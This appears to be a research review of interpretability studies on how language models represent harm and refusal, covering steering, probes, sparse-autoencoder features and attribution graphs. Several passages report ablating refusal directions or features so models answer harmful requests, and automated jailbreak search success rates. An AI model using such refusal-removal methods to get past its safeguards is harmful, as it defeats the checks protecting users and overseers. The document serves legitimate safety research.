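At high steering strengths, all of Llama's replies were safe, and its MMLU accuracy fell slightly. An automated search for jailbreak wording succeeded on 50% of harmful requests, down from 94% without steering. In Qwen2 7B, steering made replies to JailbreakBench much safer, but the automated search succeeded every time with or without it. Steering along the axis from Llama's residual stream, where most other studies of harmfulness look for directions, brought no consistent improvement.

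It is unclear what the successful steering did. Subtracting a direction that represents recognised harm should make a harmful request seem harmless, and so make the model more likely to answer it. The model's judgements shifted that way in Zhao and colleagues' inversion task, but here the replies became safer. A singular value decomposition doesn't determine the sign of an axis, so the steering may actually have pushed activations towards harm. It may also have produced vague or damaged replies that Llama Guard did not flag. Shah and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same size, which would help to distinguish these possibilities. Strong steering can change behaviour even along an axis that the model doesn't normally use, so steering alone doesn't show that Llama uses this one.

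### Harms that have different directions

Zhao and colleagues used the same collection of harms, CatQA, and found more variety across its categories. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category at the same two tokens as before. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for the hate, harassment and violence category had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories. The average for that category's refusal direction was 0.89.

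We can compare these figures with effective rank. If every pair among n directions of length one has the same cosine similarity ρ, the largest axis holds

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

of the total. With 11 categories, a similarity of 0.6 gives 64% and an effective rank of 10, while 0.89 gives 90% and an effective rank of 6. Even the refusal directions, which are very similar, would not have an effective rank of 1. In the example with 55 probes, the similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95. (The calculation treats one category's averages as if they held for every pair, so it is only a rough guide.)

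Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the differences affect the model's answers. Using the inversion task, they took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracted one category's harmfulness direction at a time, and counted how often Qwen2 7B answered "No", judging the request harmless.

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | Answers of "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
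| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The average direction changed the judgement only about half the time, so a single axis doesn't fully control how Qwen2 7B judges this kind of harm. The political campaigning result is harder to interpret because that category includes lobbying and election advertising, which the model may barely treat as harmful. That category's direction may therefore be a poor estimate of harmfulness in general.

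Harmfulness directions were more alike in Llama 2 7B than in Llama 3 8B or Qwen2 7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer models make finer distinctions between harms, and that Llama 2's more unified representation helped Latent Guard generalise on that model.

The same list of harms looks almost one-dimensional in one study and clearly multidimensional in the other. The two studies used different models, tokens and methods for finding directions. A common set of harmless prompts could have raised the similarities in both.

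### Matching each harm with harmless prompts

A later experiment comes close to the reanalysis that would test the baseline. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, built 100 pairs of prompts for each of the 11 CatQA categories. The prompts in each pair have nearly the same topic and sentence form. For example, one asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors and the other for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes.

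They computed a harm vector v for each category at the last token of the request, and a general harm vector from another 100 pairs drawn from all the categories. With u as the unit vector along the general one, they kept only what was specific to the category:

remainder = v − (v·u)u

If the categories shared everything that makes them harmful, steering along these remainders should not affect a model's judgements of harm. Park and colleagues added each remainder to the representations of harmless requests in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and asked the models whether the requests could cause harm.

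The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models much more likely to answer "Certainly". Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect. The order of the 11 categories by effect size was nearly the same in every model, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

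The general vector seems to contain most of what the models treat as harmful in malware and fraud, but hate and adult content seem to have a component that it doesn't capture. This fits the inversion test on Qwen2 7B, where directions for hate and adult content were interchangeable but the average direction often failed. The evidence for the compression reading is therefore mixed, since many harms are close to a common category but a few are partly outside it.

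The experiment doesn't show how important the remainders are on ordinary requests. Park and colleagues rescaled them all to the same length before adding them, so even a very small remainder produced a strong push. They also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, which again confounds harm with refusal.

The effects on refusal followed a different pattern. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the remainder for hate raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless requests.

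Park and colleagues also found that adding a remainder at one layer usually brought later activations closer to the general harm vector than adding random perpendicular directions did. The remainder has no component along the general vector at the layer where they add it, so later layers must convert some of it into that direction. A model that first represents particular harms and then combines them would behave this way.

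### Directions that follow the words

All of these directions come from comparing two lists of prompts, which differ in vocabulary as well as in harm. Shah and colleagues searched 300 other texts for the words their probes scored highest. The top ten for weapons at layer 16 included "terrorism", but also "the", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". Nine of the ten were also top words for data theft at layer 19, so what these two probes have in common is not obviously harm. In other examples, a probe gave 0.92 to the word "weapons" in a sentence about a chef's "cooking weapons" and 0.85 to "threat" in a thunderstorm forecast.

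A linear classifier can pick up such cues even from a network with random weights, because different words still produce different activations and the classifier can learn which activations go with which list.

In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace looked for this effect in 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, saved at successive stages of training. At each checkpoint, they computed difference-in-means directions for seven kinds of harm, with Alpaca prompts as the baseline. Near the start of training, the directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of about 0.9 on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

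| Test near the start of training | Score |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same collections | about 0.9 or higher |
| The same prompts reworded with different vocabulary | 0.6–0.8 |
| Harmful prompts against harmless copies with the same sentence structure | 0.5–0.7 |

When Maruyama and Pace assigned the labels at random, the average score was 0.51, so the method does not succeed with arbitrary labels. The score for a direction separating true from false statements started much lower and improved gradually. The early success therefore seems to come from the particular lists of prompts, not from linear directions in general.

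At the first checkpoint, the directions for violence, financial crime and a few other harms were already close together, and the one for privacy violations was further away. This pattern changed most in the first part of training and then stayed fairly stable. At the first checkpoint, the model could not yet have grouped these harms by meaning, so the initial pattern must come from the prompts. Similar directions for different harms can therefore reflect similar wording, which may also explain similarities among the 55 probes.

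Wording does not explain everything in the finished model. By the end of training, the directions also scored highly on the reworded prompts. Those from the later part of training could raise the finished model's refusals in a predictable way, while the earliest ones could not. (That failure is weak evidence on its own, because training had reorganised the activations in the meantime.)

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the 55 probes, in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the model's last-layer activations, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test prompts while keeping their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In a further version, GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless prompts. The table shows the share of prompts that the classifiers labelled correctly.

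| Test prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original, harmful | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Made harmless, same structure | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| Made harmless and rephrased | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The classifiers labeled about 80% of the harmless copies as harmful, which means they relied mostly on how the prompts were phrased. Classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original prompts, and most scored above 95%. Activations from Llama's first layer were enough for 97.9% accuracy on prompts like those in the training set.

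A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without such comparisons. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for two controls for any property defined by two sets of texts: a test with random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the sets.

Directions taken from the last token of the request have a further problem, because the activation there depends heavily on which token it is. In the data for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84% of harmful instructions end in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. Prompts' projections onto the harm direction had correlations of about 0.99 between models with the same training recipe, but the correlation fell to 0.74 after subtracting the average for each final token. If most harmless prompts in a shared baseline end in a full stop and the harmful ones do not, the full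 stop affects every category's direction and makes the directions look more alike. Park and colleagues' matched pairs should largely avoid this.

These results don't show that models lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to classify prompts as safe or harmful, it correctly classified at least 99.5% of the prompts in each of four collections. But these were the original prompts, which are easy to classify by their wording. Asking the model to classify the harmless copies would be a more revealing test.

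## Eleven kinds of refusal and one shared control

Directions for different harms may look alike because the model groups the harms together, or only because it refuses all of them. Refusals that have nothing to do with harm can help separate these explanations. Chat models also decline when a question leaves out necessary information, when a user asks for something the model cannot do, and when someone treats the model as a person. If one direction controls these refusals too, it doesn't represent harm alone.

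Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found 11 clearly different directions, but adding any of them to Gemma's activations made the model refuse almost everything. They conclude that the directions work as a single control, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model words its refusal. The evidence for this is stronger from adding the directions than from ablating them.

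### The 11 sets of prompts

Seven of the sets concern safety. One contains harmful requests from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with safety labels. Four come from SORRY-Bench and cover hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. The sixth is the safety-related part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. The seventh comes from XSTest.

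The other four sets also come from CoCoNot:

- humanising requests, which treat the model as a person;
- incomplete requests, which lack information that the model needs;
- unsupported requests, such as transcribing an audio file;
- indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer.

The paper calls the XSTest set "over-refusal", but according to its appendix, the refusal side contains XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, and the other side contains the harmless prompts with alarming words. This direction therefore separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar, and is little help in explaining why models refuse harmless requests.

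For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones, using activations at a template token just before the reply. Choosing other prompts from the same set barely changed the direction in Gemma, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99.

### Two groups of directions

The cosines between directions from different sets were much lower, typically 0.4 to 0.6 according to the researchers. A clustering algorithm separated the directions for the seven safety sets from those for the other four. Below are the averages of the researchers' figures for Gemma within and between these two groups.

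| Pairs of directions | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both from safety sets | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both from other sets | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One from each group | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Ten of the 11 sets take their harmless prompts from the same WildGuardMix pool, so the two groups may be further apart than these averages suggest. The same caveat applies to the 55 probes for kinds of harm.

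The source of the prompts also seems to matter. The CoCoNot safety direction is closer to the direction for indeterminate requests (0.72), which also come from CoCoNot, than to the direction for harmful requests from WildGuardMix (0.66). Topic is a less likely explanation, because every set covered many subjects. When a language model sorted the prompts into 18 subjects, the largest accounted for only 12% of them.

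One comparison doesn't fit the idea of a single refusal signal. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction between harmless prompts labelled as refused and harmless prompts labelled as answered. Its average cosine similarity with the direction between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones was only about 0.10. If activations at this token represented only the decision to refuse, the two directions should have been similar. But directions for refusals of harmless requests varied more between samples, and the comparison depends on accurate labels.

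### Refusals with different reasons

The researchers steered Gemma on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. At the highest strength, it refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction.

The directions had clearer effects on the wording. The table shows parts of Gemma's replies to a question about how to steal money from an old lady.

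| Prompts used to find the direction | Part of the reply |
|---|---|
| Humanising requests | "I am not a person, I don't have feelings or thoughts" |
| Incomplete requests | "I'm sorry, I don't know what that means." |
| Unsupported requests | "I'm just a text-based AI; I don't have a body" |
| Crimes | "It's not right to steal money from anyone" |
| Professional advice | "I am not a lawyer, and I cannot provide legal advice." |

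The question is clear, so the second reply gives a false reason for refusing. Steering can evidently make a model state a reason unrelated to the request.

A judge model classified the replies to 25 harmful requests for each direction, as a check on whether these examples were representative. With the humanising and unsupported directions, all of Gemma's replies cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. For every safety direction, the most common reason given was safety or ethics.

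The pattern was weaker in the other two models. In Llama, the humanising direction still produced more replies about safety than about the model's limitations. In Qwen, 60% of the replies produced with the direction for incomplete requests weren't refusals, although the unsteered model had refused all of those requests. This is an exception to the claim that every direction increases refusals.

The researchers also rewrote prompts, keeping the topic but changing the likely reason for refusal, and recomputed the directions. After they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of replies citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites that did the reverse had small effects, raising the number of safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. The other two rewrites did not have the intended effect.

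### Whether the similar rates only reflect saturation

When a model refuses nearly every prompt, all directions appear to work equally well. The results at the highest strength are therefore weak evidence for a shared control. An appendix also reports Gemma's refusals at lower strengths.

| Strength | Harmful refused, safety directions | Harmful refused, other directions | Harmless refused, safety directions | Harmless refused, other directions |
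|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 89–95% | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 91–96% | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 94–100% | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At strengths 30 and 60, every safety direction caused more refusals of harmless prompts than any of the other four directions, so the near-identical rates at strength 100 are largely a result of saturation. Refusal rates on harmful prompts are even less informative because they were close to the maximum at every strength.

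However, the two groups could still work through the same control if one is simply better aligned with it. Suppose that refusal depends on the projection onto a single direction s. Adding αr to an activation raises that projection by

α (r·s)

If r·s is 0.6 for a safety direction and 0.3 for another direction, the second needs twice the strength to have the same effect. The refusal rates on harmless prompts roughly fit this. They were 47% to 71% for the non-safety directions at strength 60, and 56% to 82% for the safety directions at strength 30. Two separate controls with different thresholds could produce similar rates, so these results show only that a single control is possible.

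The starting refusal rate is also uncertain. The researchers chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones, but Gemma's actual rate on the harmless prompts was probably lower. If it had been 50%, weak steering would have reduced it to between 20% and 29%, which would contradict the idea that both kinds of refusal rise together. When the researchers measured unsteered Llama on these prompts, it refused 44% of the harmful ones and 26% of the harmless ones.

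In Llama, weak steering was more selective. At strength 1, the safety directions raised the refusal rate by 12 to 16 percentage points for harmful prompts but by only 4 to 7 for harmless ones. The harmful prompts that the model answers without steering may be closer to the refusal threshold than harmless ones, in which case a single control would affect them first.

### Shared and specialised features

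To see what the directions have in common, the researchers used SAEs for three layers of Gemma, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. They scored a feature by how much more often it was active on the refusal side of a set than on the harmless side:

score = share of refusal-side prompts − share of harmless prompts

They then added up each set's highest-scoring features, weighted by how active they were. Each sum closely matched the set's difference-in-means direction, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. This shows that a few features can account for each direction, but it doesn't show that different directions depend on the same features.

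The evidence for shared features comes from comparing the 1,000 highest-scoring features in each set. According to the current version of the paper, about 880 of these appear in all 11 sets at each layer. But the paper also reports that some pairs of sets share only 731 to 787 features. The two results can't both be right, because 11 sets can't share more features than any two of them do. An earlier version gave 421 to 591 features shared by all 11 sets, which is possible given the pair counts.

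Even the lower overlap figures may be too high. Very few SAE features are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish the two sides. The shared harmless prompts could increase the overlap further.

The researchers describe the other features as a long tail, specific to certain topics or styles of refusal, such as audio transcription, stock tips and harassment through ridicule. GPT-4 generated these descriptions from the prompts that activated each feature most strongly, and the descriptions changed depending on which prompts it was given. It labeled one feature as missing input when given examples from all the sets, as malware and doxxing when given requests about crime, and as translating attached media when given unsupported requests. Such a feature might be a general refusal signal that GPT-4 labeled by the topic of the prompts.

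Adding the average of a set's ten highest-scoring features also made Gemma refuse more, while random features had a much weaker and less regular effect. At a middle strength, the features for inappropriate topics made it refuse 77% of harmful prompts and 49% of harmless ones, while those for unsupported requests made it refuse 58% and 56%. The features therefore differ in how well they separate harmful from harmless prompts, which would not be expected from a single control unless they differed only in strength.

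### What ablation removes

To test whether the models normally depend on these directions, Joad and colleagues pooled new prompts from all 11 sets and measured how many refusals turned into answers when they ablated each direction. They also tried directions from mixtures of the sets. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
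| Harmful requests, WildGuardMix | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crimes, SORRY-Bench | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| XSTest | 91.8% | 39.8% | 1.3% |
| Humanising requests | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Three prompts from each set (average of five samples) | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short questions that drew clear refusals, from all sets (average of five samples) | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
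| Curated requests, WildGuardMix | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

Directions from a single set transferred very unevenly. In Gemma, adding any one of the 11 could make the model refuse nearly everything, but removing any one stopped at most 14.1% of refusals. Gemma must therefore be able to refuse without relying on any single direction among them.

The paper's main results section reports that a direction from mixed prompts stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma, but the appendix shows that these figures come from different methods. The Qwen figure comes from curated WildGuardMix requests, which aren't a mixture of the sets. The other two come from the best of five samples of short questions. Taking three prompts from each set worked much less well, and in Qwen the result varied from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on the sample.

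Llama's figures may also be too high. The researchers tested it on 256 requests that a small Qwen model had refused, but Llama itself refused only 203 of the pooled requests, so it would probably have answered some of the 256 without ablation.

The two rows for WildGuardMix are the most puzzling. Both directions contrast harmful and harmless requests from the same collection, yet one stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals and the other stopped 75.8%. Directions from different samples of WildGuardMix have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in Gemma, so the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Whatever the reason, a direction's failure to stop other kinds of refusal is poor evidence that its own kind has a separate mechanism.

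It is therefore hard to say how much a safety direction affects refusals unrelated to safety. In Gemma, ablating the WildGuardMix direction in the first row of the table stopped none of these refusals, while ablating the curated direction stopped 25.0%. In a separate test, ablating a direction the paper calls "safety-derived" stopped more than half of them, leaving between 34% and 45% in place.

The evidence for a shared control is stronger in Qwen than in Llama. The curated direction stopped 92.4% of safety refusals and 75.7% of the other refusals in Qwen, compared with 64.5% and 53.3% in Llama.

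The scoring may understate the effect on incomplete requests because the classifier sometimes counts a clarifying question as a refusal. In one example, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend likes. A model that has stopped refusing may still need to ask such questions.

### Matching a lack of knowledge with a safety rule

A better comparison would give each kind of refusal its own harmless prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 groups of four closely matched requests. One request in each group is about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number. Another has the same form but is about a real and sensitive target. The other two are answerable versions of the first two.

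They subtracted each answerable version from its partner and averaged the differences to get a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction. Across versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. These values are well above the average of 0.42 between the two groups in Gemma, although choosing the highest layer biases them upward.

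The researchers also report that both directions have projections of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the axis midway between them. This adds nothing new, because for two unit vectors with cosine ρ the projection is always

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92, and even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71.

Probes provide more useful evidence. Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate requests refused for safety from answerable versions of those requests. It also separated requests refused for lack of knowledge from their answerable versions with 80% to 86% accuracy, about the same as for safety refusals. The probe must have learned something the two kinds of refusal share, which is easier to explain if it detects refusal in general than if it detects harm. But harm could explain part of the transfer, because a request for a fictional person's phone number may still look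 like an invasion of privacy.

Probes trained on knowledge refusals were about 95% accurate on those refusals but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. They may have relied on an easier cue, such as made-up names, instead of learning the shared signal.

The two kinds differed most in the last few layers. The shared part of their directions made words such as "sorry" more likely and "sure" less likely. The difference between the directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". In one example, steering along the part specific to each kind also changed the reason the model gave for refusing. The researchers suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

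These results favour the output reading. A request for help with a crime is dangerous and a question with a missing attachment isn't, but the model should not answer either one normally. A control that works for both is therefore more likely to represent the response than the kind of situation. One could stretch the compression reading to include a category of requests that call for something other than a normal answer, but that category would be hard to distinguish from the decision not to answer normally. Models may still have a narrower category of harm that feeds into this decision, and the non-safety refusals that survive ablation in Gemma suggest that the control isn't completely shared.

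Similar work has begun on models that take images. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) builds a refusal direction entirely from harmless questions that can't be answered from the picture. It compares this direction with random ones and with directions built from shuffled labels, which helps to rule out effects that any large change to the model's activations would have.

### Models trained to give partial answers

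If refusal is low-dimensional because the output is a simple choice, then training a model to give more varied responses should change its internal structure. OpenAI has trained models this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method based on whether the reply is safe rather than whether to refuse the request. The model can answer directly, answer partially without dangerous detail, or refuse and offer alternatives.

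During reinforcement learning, one score h measures how helpful a reply is and another score s measures how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

For example, a detailed but dangerous reply with h = 1 and s = 0 gets no reward. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, while a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. The reward therefore encourages the model to find something useful that it can safely say.

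The researchers illustrate the problem with a question about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which they had trained to refuse, answered fully when the question used neutral technical language, but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the details and offered general safety guidance.

They also trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the replies from the safe-completion model as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

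Such a pair would be ideal for testing the two readings. If the output reading is right, describing the activations at the template tokens should take more dimensions in the safe-completion model, and ablating one direction might stop its outright refusals without turning partial answers into complete ones. If the model instead groups different harms together while it reads a request, that grouping could remain at the request's last token even as the replies become more varied. The result could still be ambiguous, because a single direction might control how much detail a model gives.

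No published study appears to have made these measurements. Yuan and colleagues report only how the models behave. The closest work is *ALTSTEER* (2026), which steers activations towards explanations and safe alternatives and is designed not to change which requests the model refuses. If the method works, it would show that steering can produce constructive refusals, but a model trained to give them might represent them differently.

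## From features of particular harms to a general refusal signal

We can't infer from a shared control for refusals whether requests about fraud and weapons trigger it separately or first activate a general representation of harm. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods can help distinguish these possibilities because they let researchers suppress one group of features and see how the others respond.

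### Suppressing harm features in Gemma and Llama

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such a connection in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected features in two steps:

1. In each layer, they took the 10 features whose directions were closest to the difference-in-means refusal direction.
2. From these, they kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the reply. The estimate compares "I", which usually opens a refusal, with the word that the model produces when the refusal direction is absent.

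The first step was necessary because the second one alone often picked irrelevant features in Gemma, such as ones for creativity or programming syntax.

Yeo and colleagues selected features separately for each of seven CatQA categories, leaving out the four whose requests the models refused less than about 80% of the time. Seven of the 20 features in Gemma and 10 of the 20 in Llama were selected for every category. Suppressing these common features led to many more harmful replies than suppressing the features specific to a category, even on requests from that category. In Llama, suppressing the specific features had little effect. They therefore call the common features "refusal features" and the specific ones "harm features".

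These names depend on how many categories share a feature, not on what the feature represents. Some harm features also appear in several categories and seem to represent violence, legal terms or consequences. Yeo and colleagues suggest there may be intermediate steps between harm and refusal, such as a judgement about legality. If so, the categories would converge in stages.

To test whether harm features drive refusal features, the researchers multiplied the harm features' activations by −3. They then measured how much of the refusal features' activation disappeared at the template tokens:

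suppression rate = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

For comparison, they did the same with a random set of features 100 times as large.

| Model | Suppression rate, harm features | Suppression rate, random features | Drop in probability of "I", harm features | Drop in probability of "I", random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

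Different harms therefore seem to feed the same few refusal features. But the selection method makes the result hard to interpret, because the researchers chose the harm features for their similarity to the refusal direction. Their average cosine with it was 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the refusal features. Changing a feature's activation from z to −3z moves the model's activation by −4z along that feature, and so by

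−4z × 0.19 = −0.76z

along the refusal direction. Random features are nearly perpendicular to that direction and barely move it. Some of the suppression could therefore come from pushing directly against refusal. A better control would use features that are just as close to the refusal direction but have nothing to do with harm.

In a second experiment, Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests that sounded harmless and that the models had answered, and had GPT-4o restate them plainly. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active on the harmless-sounding version, but the harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% less active and the harm features 49% less active. The refusal features may have a threshold that makes them sensitive to small changes in harm, or they may have inputs outside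 the 20 selected features.

In both models, suppressing all 20 features led to the fewest harmful replies for adult content and child abuse. Yeo and colleagues suggest that these requests are especially extreme. Refusals in these categories may also depend on features that the selection missed. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that adult content lay partly outside the general harm vector, although child abuse did so to a lesser extent.

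### Backup features and the problem of counting

Refusal may depend on many more than twenty features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for larger sets of features in the same two models, using 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction in each layer, then discarded groups that had little effect on the probability of "I". Ablating the remaining features led to harmful answers on 70% of prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

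Across all prompts, these sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. The search considered up to 200 features per layer in Gemma but only 10 in Llama, where ablating more produced garbled text, so the difference doesn't show that refusal is more complex in Gemma, the smaller model. The Llama count may reflect the search limit rather than what the model uses. The researchers took their refusal direction from layer 13 and excluded the first two layers. If they searched only up to layer 13, the pool would have held 11 × 10 = 110 features, exactly the number they found.

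Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts. When Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features, they got fewer harmful answers than when they ablated all of them: 372 instead of about 600 in Llama, and 103 instead of about 280 in Gemma. They conclude that some inactive features are backups, which become active when others are suppressed and keep the model refusing. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

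Backup features make dimensions hard to count. For example, suppose a model refuses when the sum of two features exceeds 0.5. On harmful requests, the main feature is 1, and if it is reduced, the backup rises by the same amount.

| Features ablated | Main | Backup | Sum | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refusal |
| Main | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refusal |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refusal |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer |

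The backup feature is always 0 on ordinary prompts, so experimenters who measure activations on those prompts will find only one dimension. If they ablate the features one at a time, they will find none that refusal depends on, but they will find two if they ablate them together. Backups could also help explain a result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where adding any one of 11 directions caused refusals, but removing any one stopped few of Gemma's refusals.

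Arditi and colleagues ablate the refusal direction at every layer and token, which also removes anything a backup writes to that direction, even if the backup is a separate feature in the SAE. A hundred features may therefore contribute to a single dimension.

Features that form a chain can also raise the count. Prakash and colleagues searched for features that interact with the first set and found several hundred more in Llama. Ablating only these led to harmful answers on 330 of 372 prompts. It also switched off 12% of the active features in the first set and reduced the activation of the rest by 81%. The two sets seem to be largely successive steps in one process, so adding up their features would count the same signal twice.

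The evidence for backups is weaker in Llama than in Gemma. After the ablation, 74% of the inactive features in Llama became active on special tokens, almost always on the marker that begins the text. That marker comes before the request, so its activation can't contain information about what the user asked. Yeo and colleagues excluded it from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large. Ablating features there may weaken refusal by disrupting the model in general. In Gemma, the inactive features became active on a wider range of tokens. Strengthening them made Gemma call meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher strengths Gemma refused to discuss meditation.

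What the features represent is also uncertain. The researchers labelled features with the kinds of harm that activated them, but the labels matched the majority judgement of three human annotators only 13% of the time. Many of the features seemed to concern punctuation or programming. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so another SAE might well have given different counts.

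### One request traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the path from a particular danger to a refusal in more detail, using the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder approximates the computation that produces later activations. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how strongly each feature affects later ones, and draw the connections for a given prompt as an attribution graph.

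One of their prompts asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise the combination, which produces a toxic gas. The refusal forms roughly as follows:

1. Individual words activate features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia.
2. These activate features for the dangers of mixing the two chemicals.
3. The danger features, together with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, activate features for harmful requests in general.
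4. The harmful-request features activate features for the assistant refusing, which make "I" more likely as the first word.

The graph also contains features for an assistant warning a user, which the refusal features and the assistant context normally suppress.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by setting groups of features in Haiku itself to a negative multiple of their usual activation.

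| Features suppressed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| None | Refuses |
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human and assistant context | Begins with a warning |

The refusal depended on both the general harmful-request features and the features for the specific danger, since Haiku wrote the advertisement when the latter were suppressed. When the researchers suppressed only the general features, the information about these particular chemicals remained available, and Haiku still responded to the danger in another way.

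To see whether requests about other harms are processed the same way, the researchers estimated the connections between features across many prompts. Features for assassination, criminals and blackmail, among others, feed into a general harmful-request feature. The specific features are mostly active in ordinary text, while the general one is usually active when a user makes a harmful request to an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned the specific concepts first and that safety training then connected them.

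Whether features for a topic activate the general harmful-request features depends on what the user wants. When someone asks Haiku how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" combine into features for making a bomb, which activate the harmful-request features. In another conversation, Haiku had written the word "bomb" without recognising a request to make one. When the researchers artificially activated a bomb-making feature at that word, harmful-request features also activated.

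In the later part of the path, several dozen features consistently contributed to refusals across 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. These features formed weakly separated groups by meaning, and Lindsey and colleagues consider the mechanism more complicated than a single linear classifier.

### What a trace can miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The researchers describe them as existence proofs, so the bleach example doesn't show how often refusals form this way.

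Some of the limits come from the method. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP outputs perfectly, so each graph includes error nodes, which stand for the difference and have no interpretation. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why attention brings information from one token to another. The interventions are an important check, but some of their effects on features follow automatically from how the researchers carry them out. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's replies.

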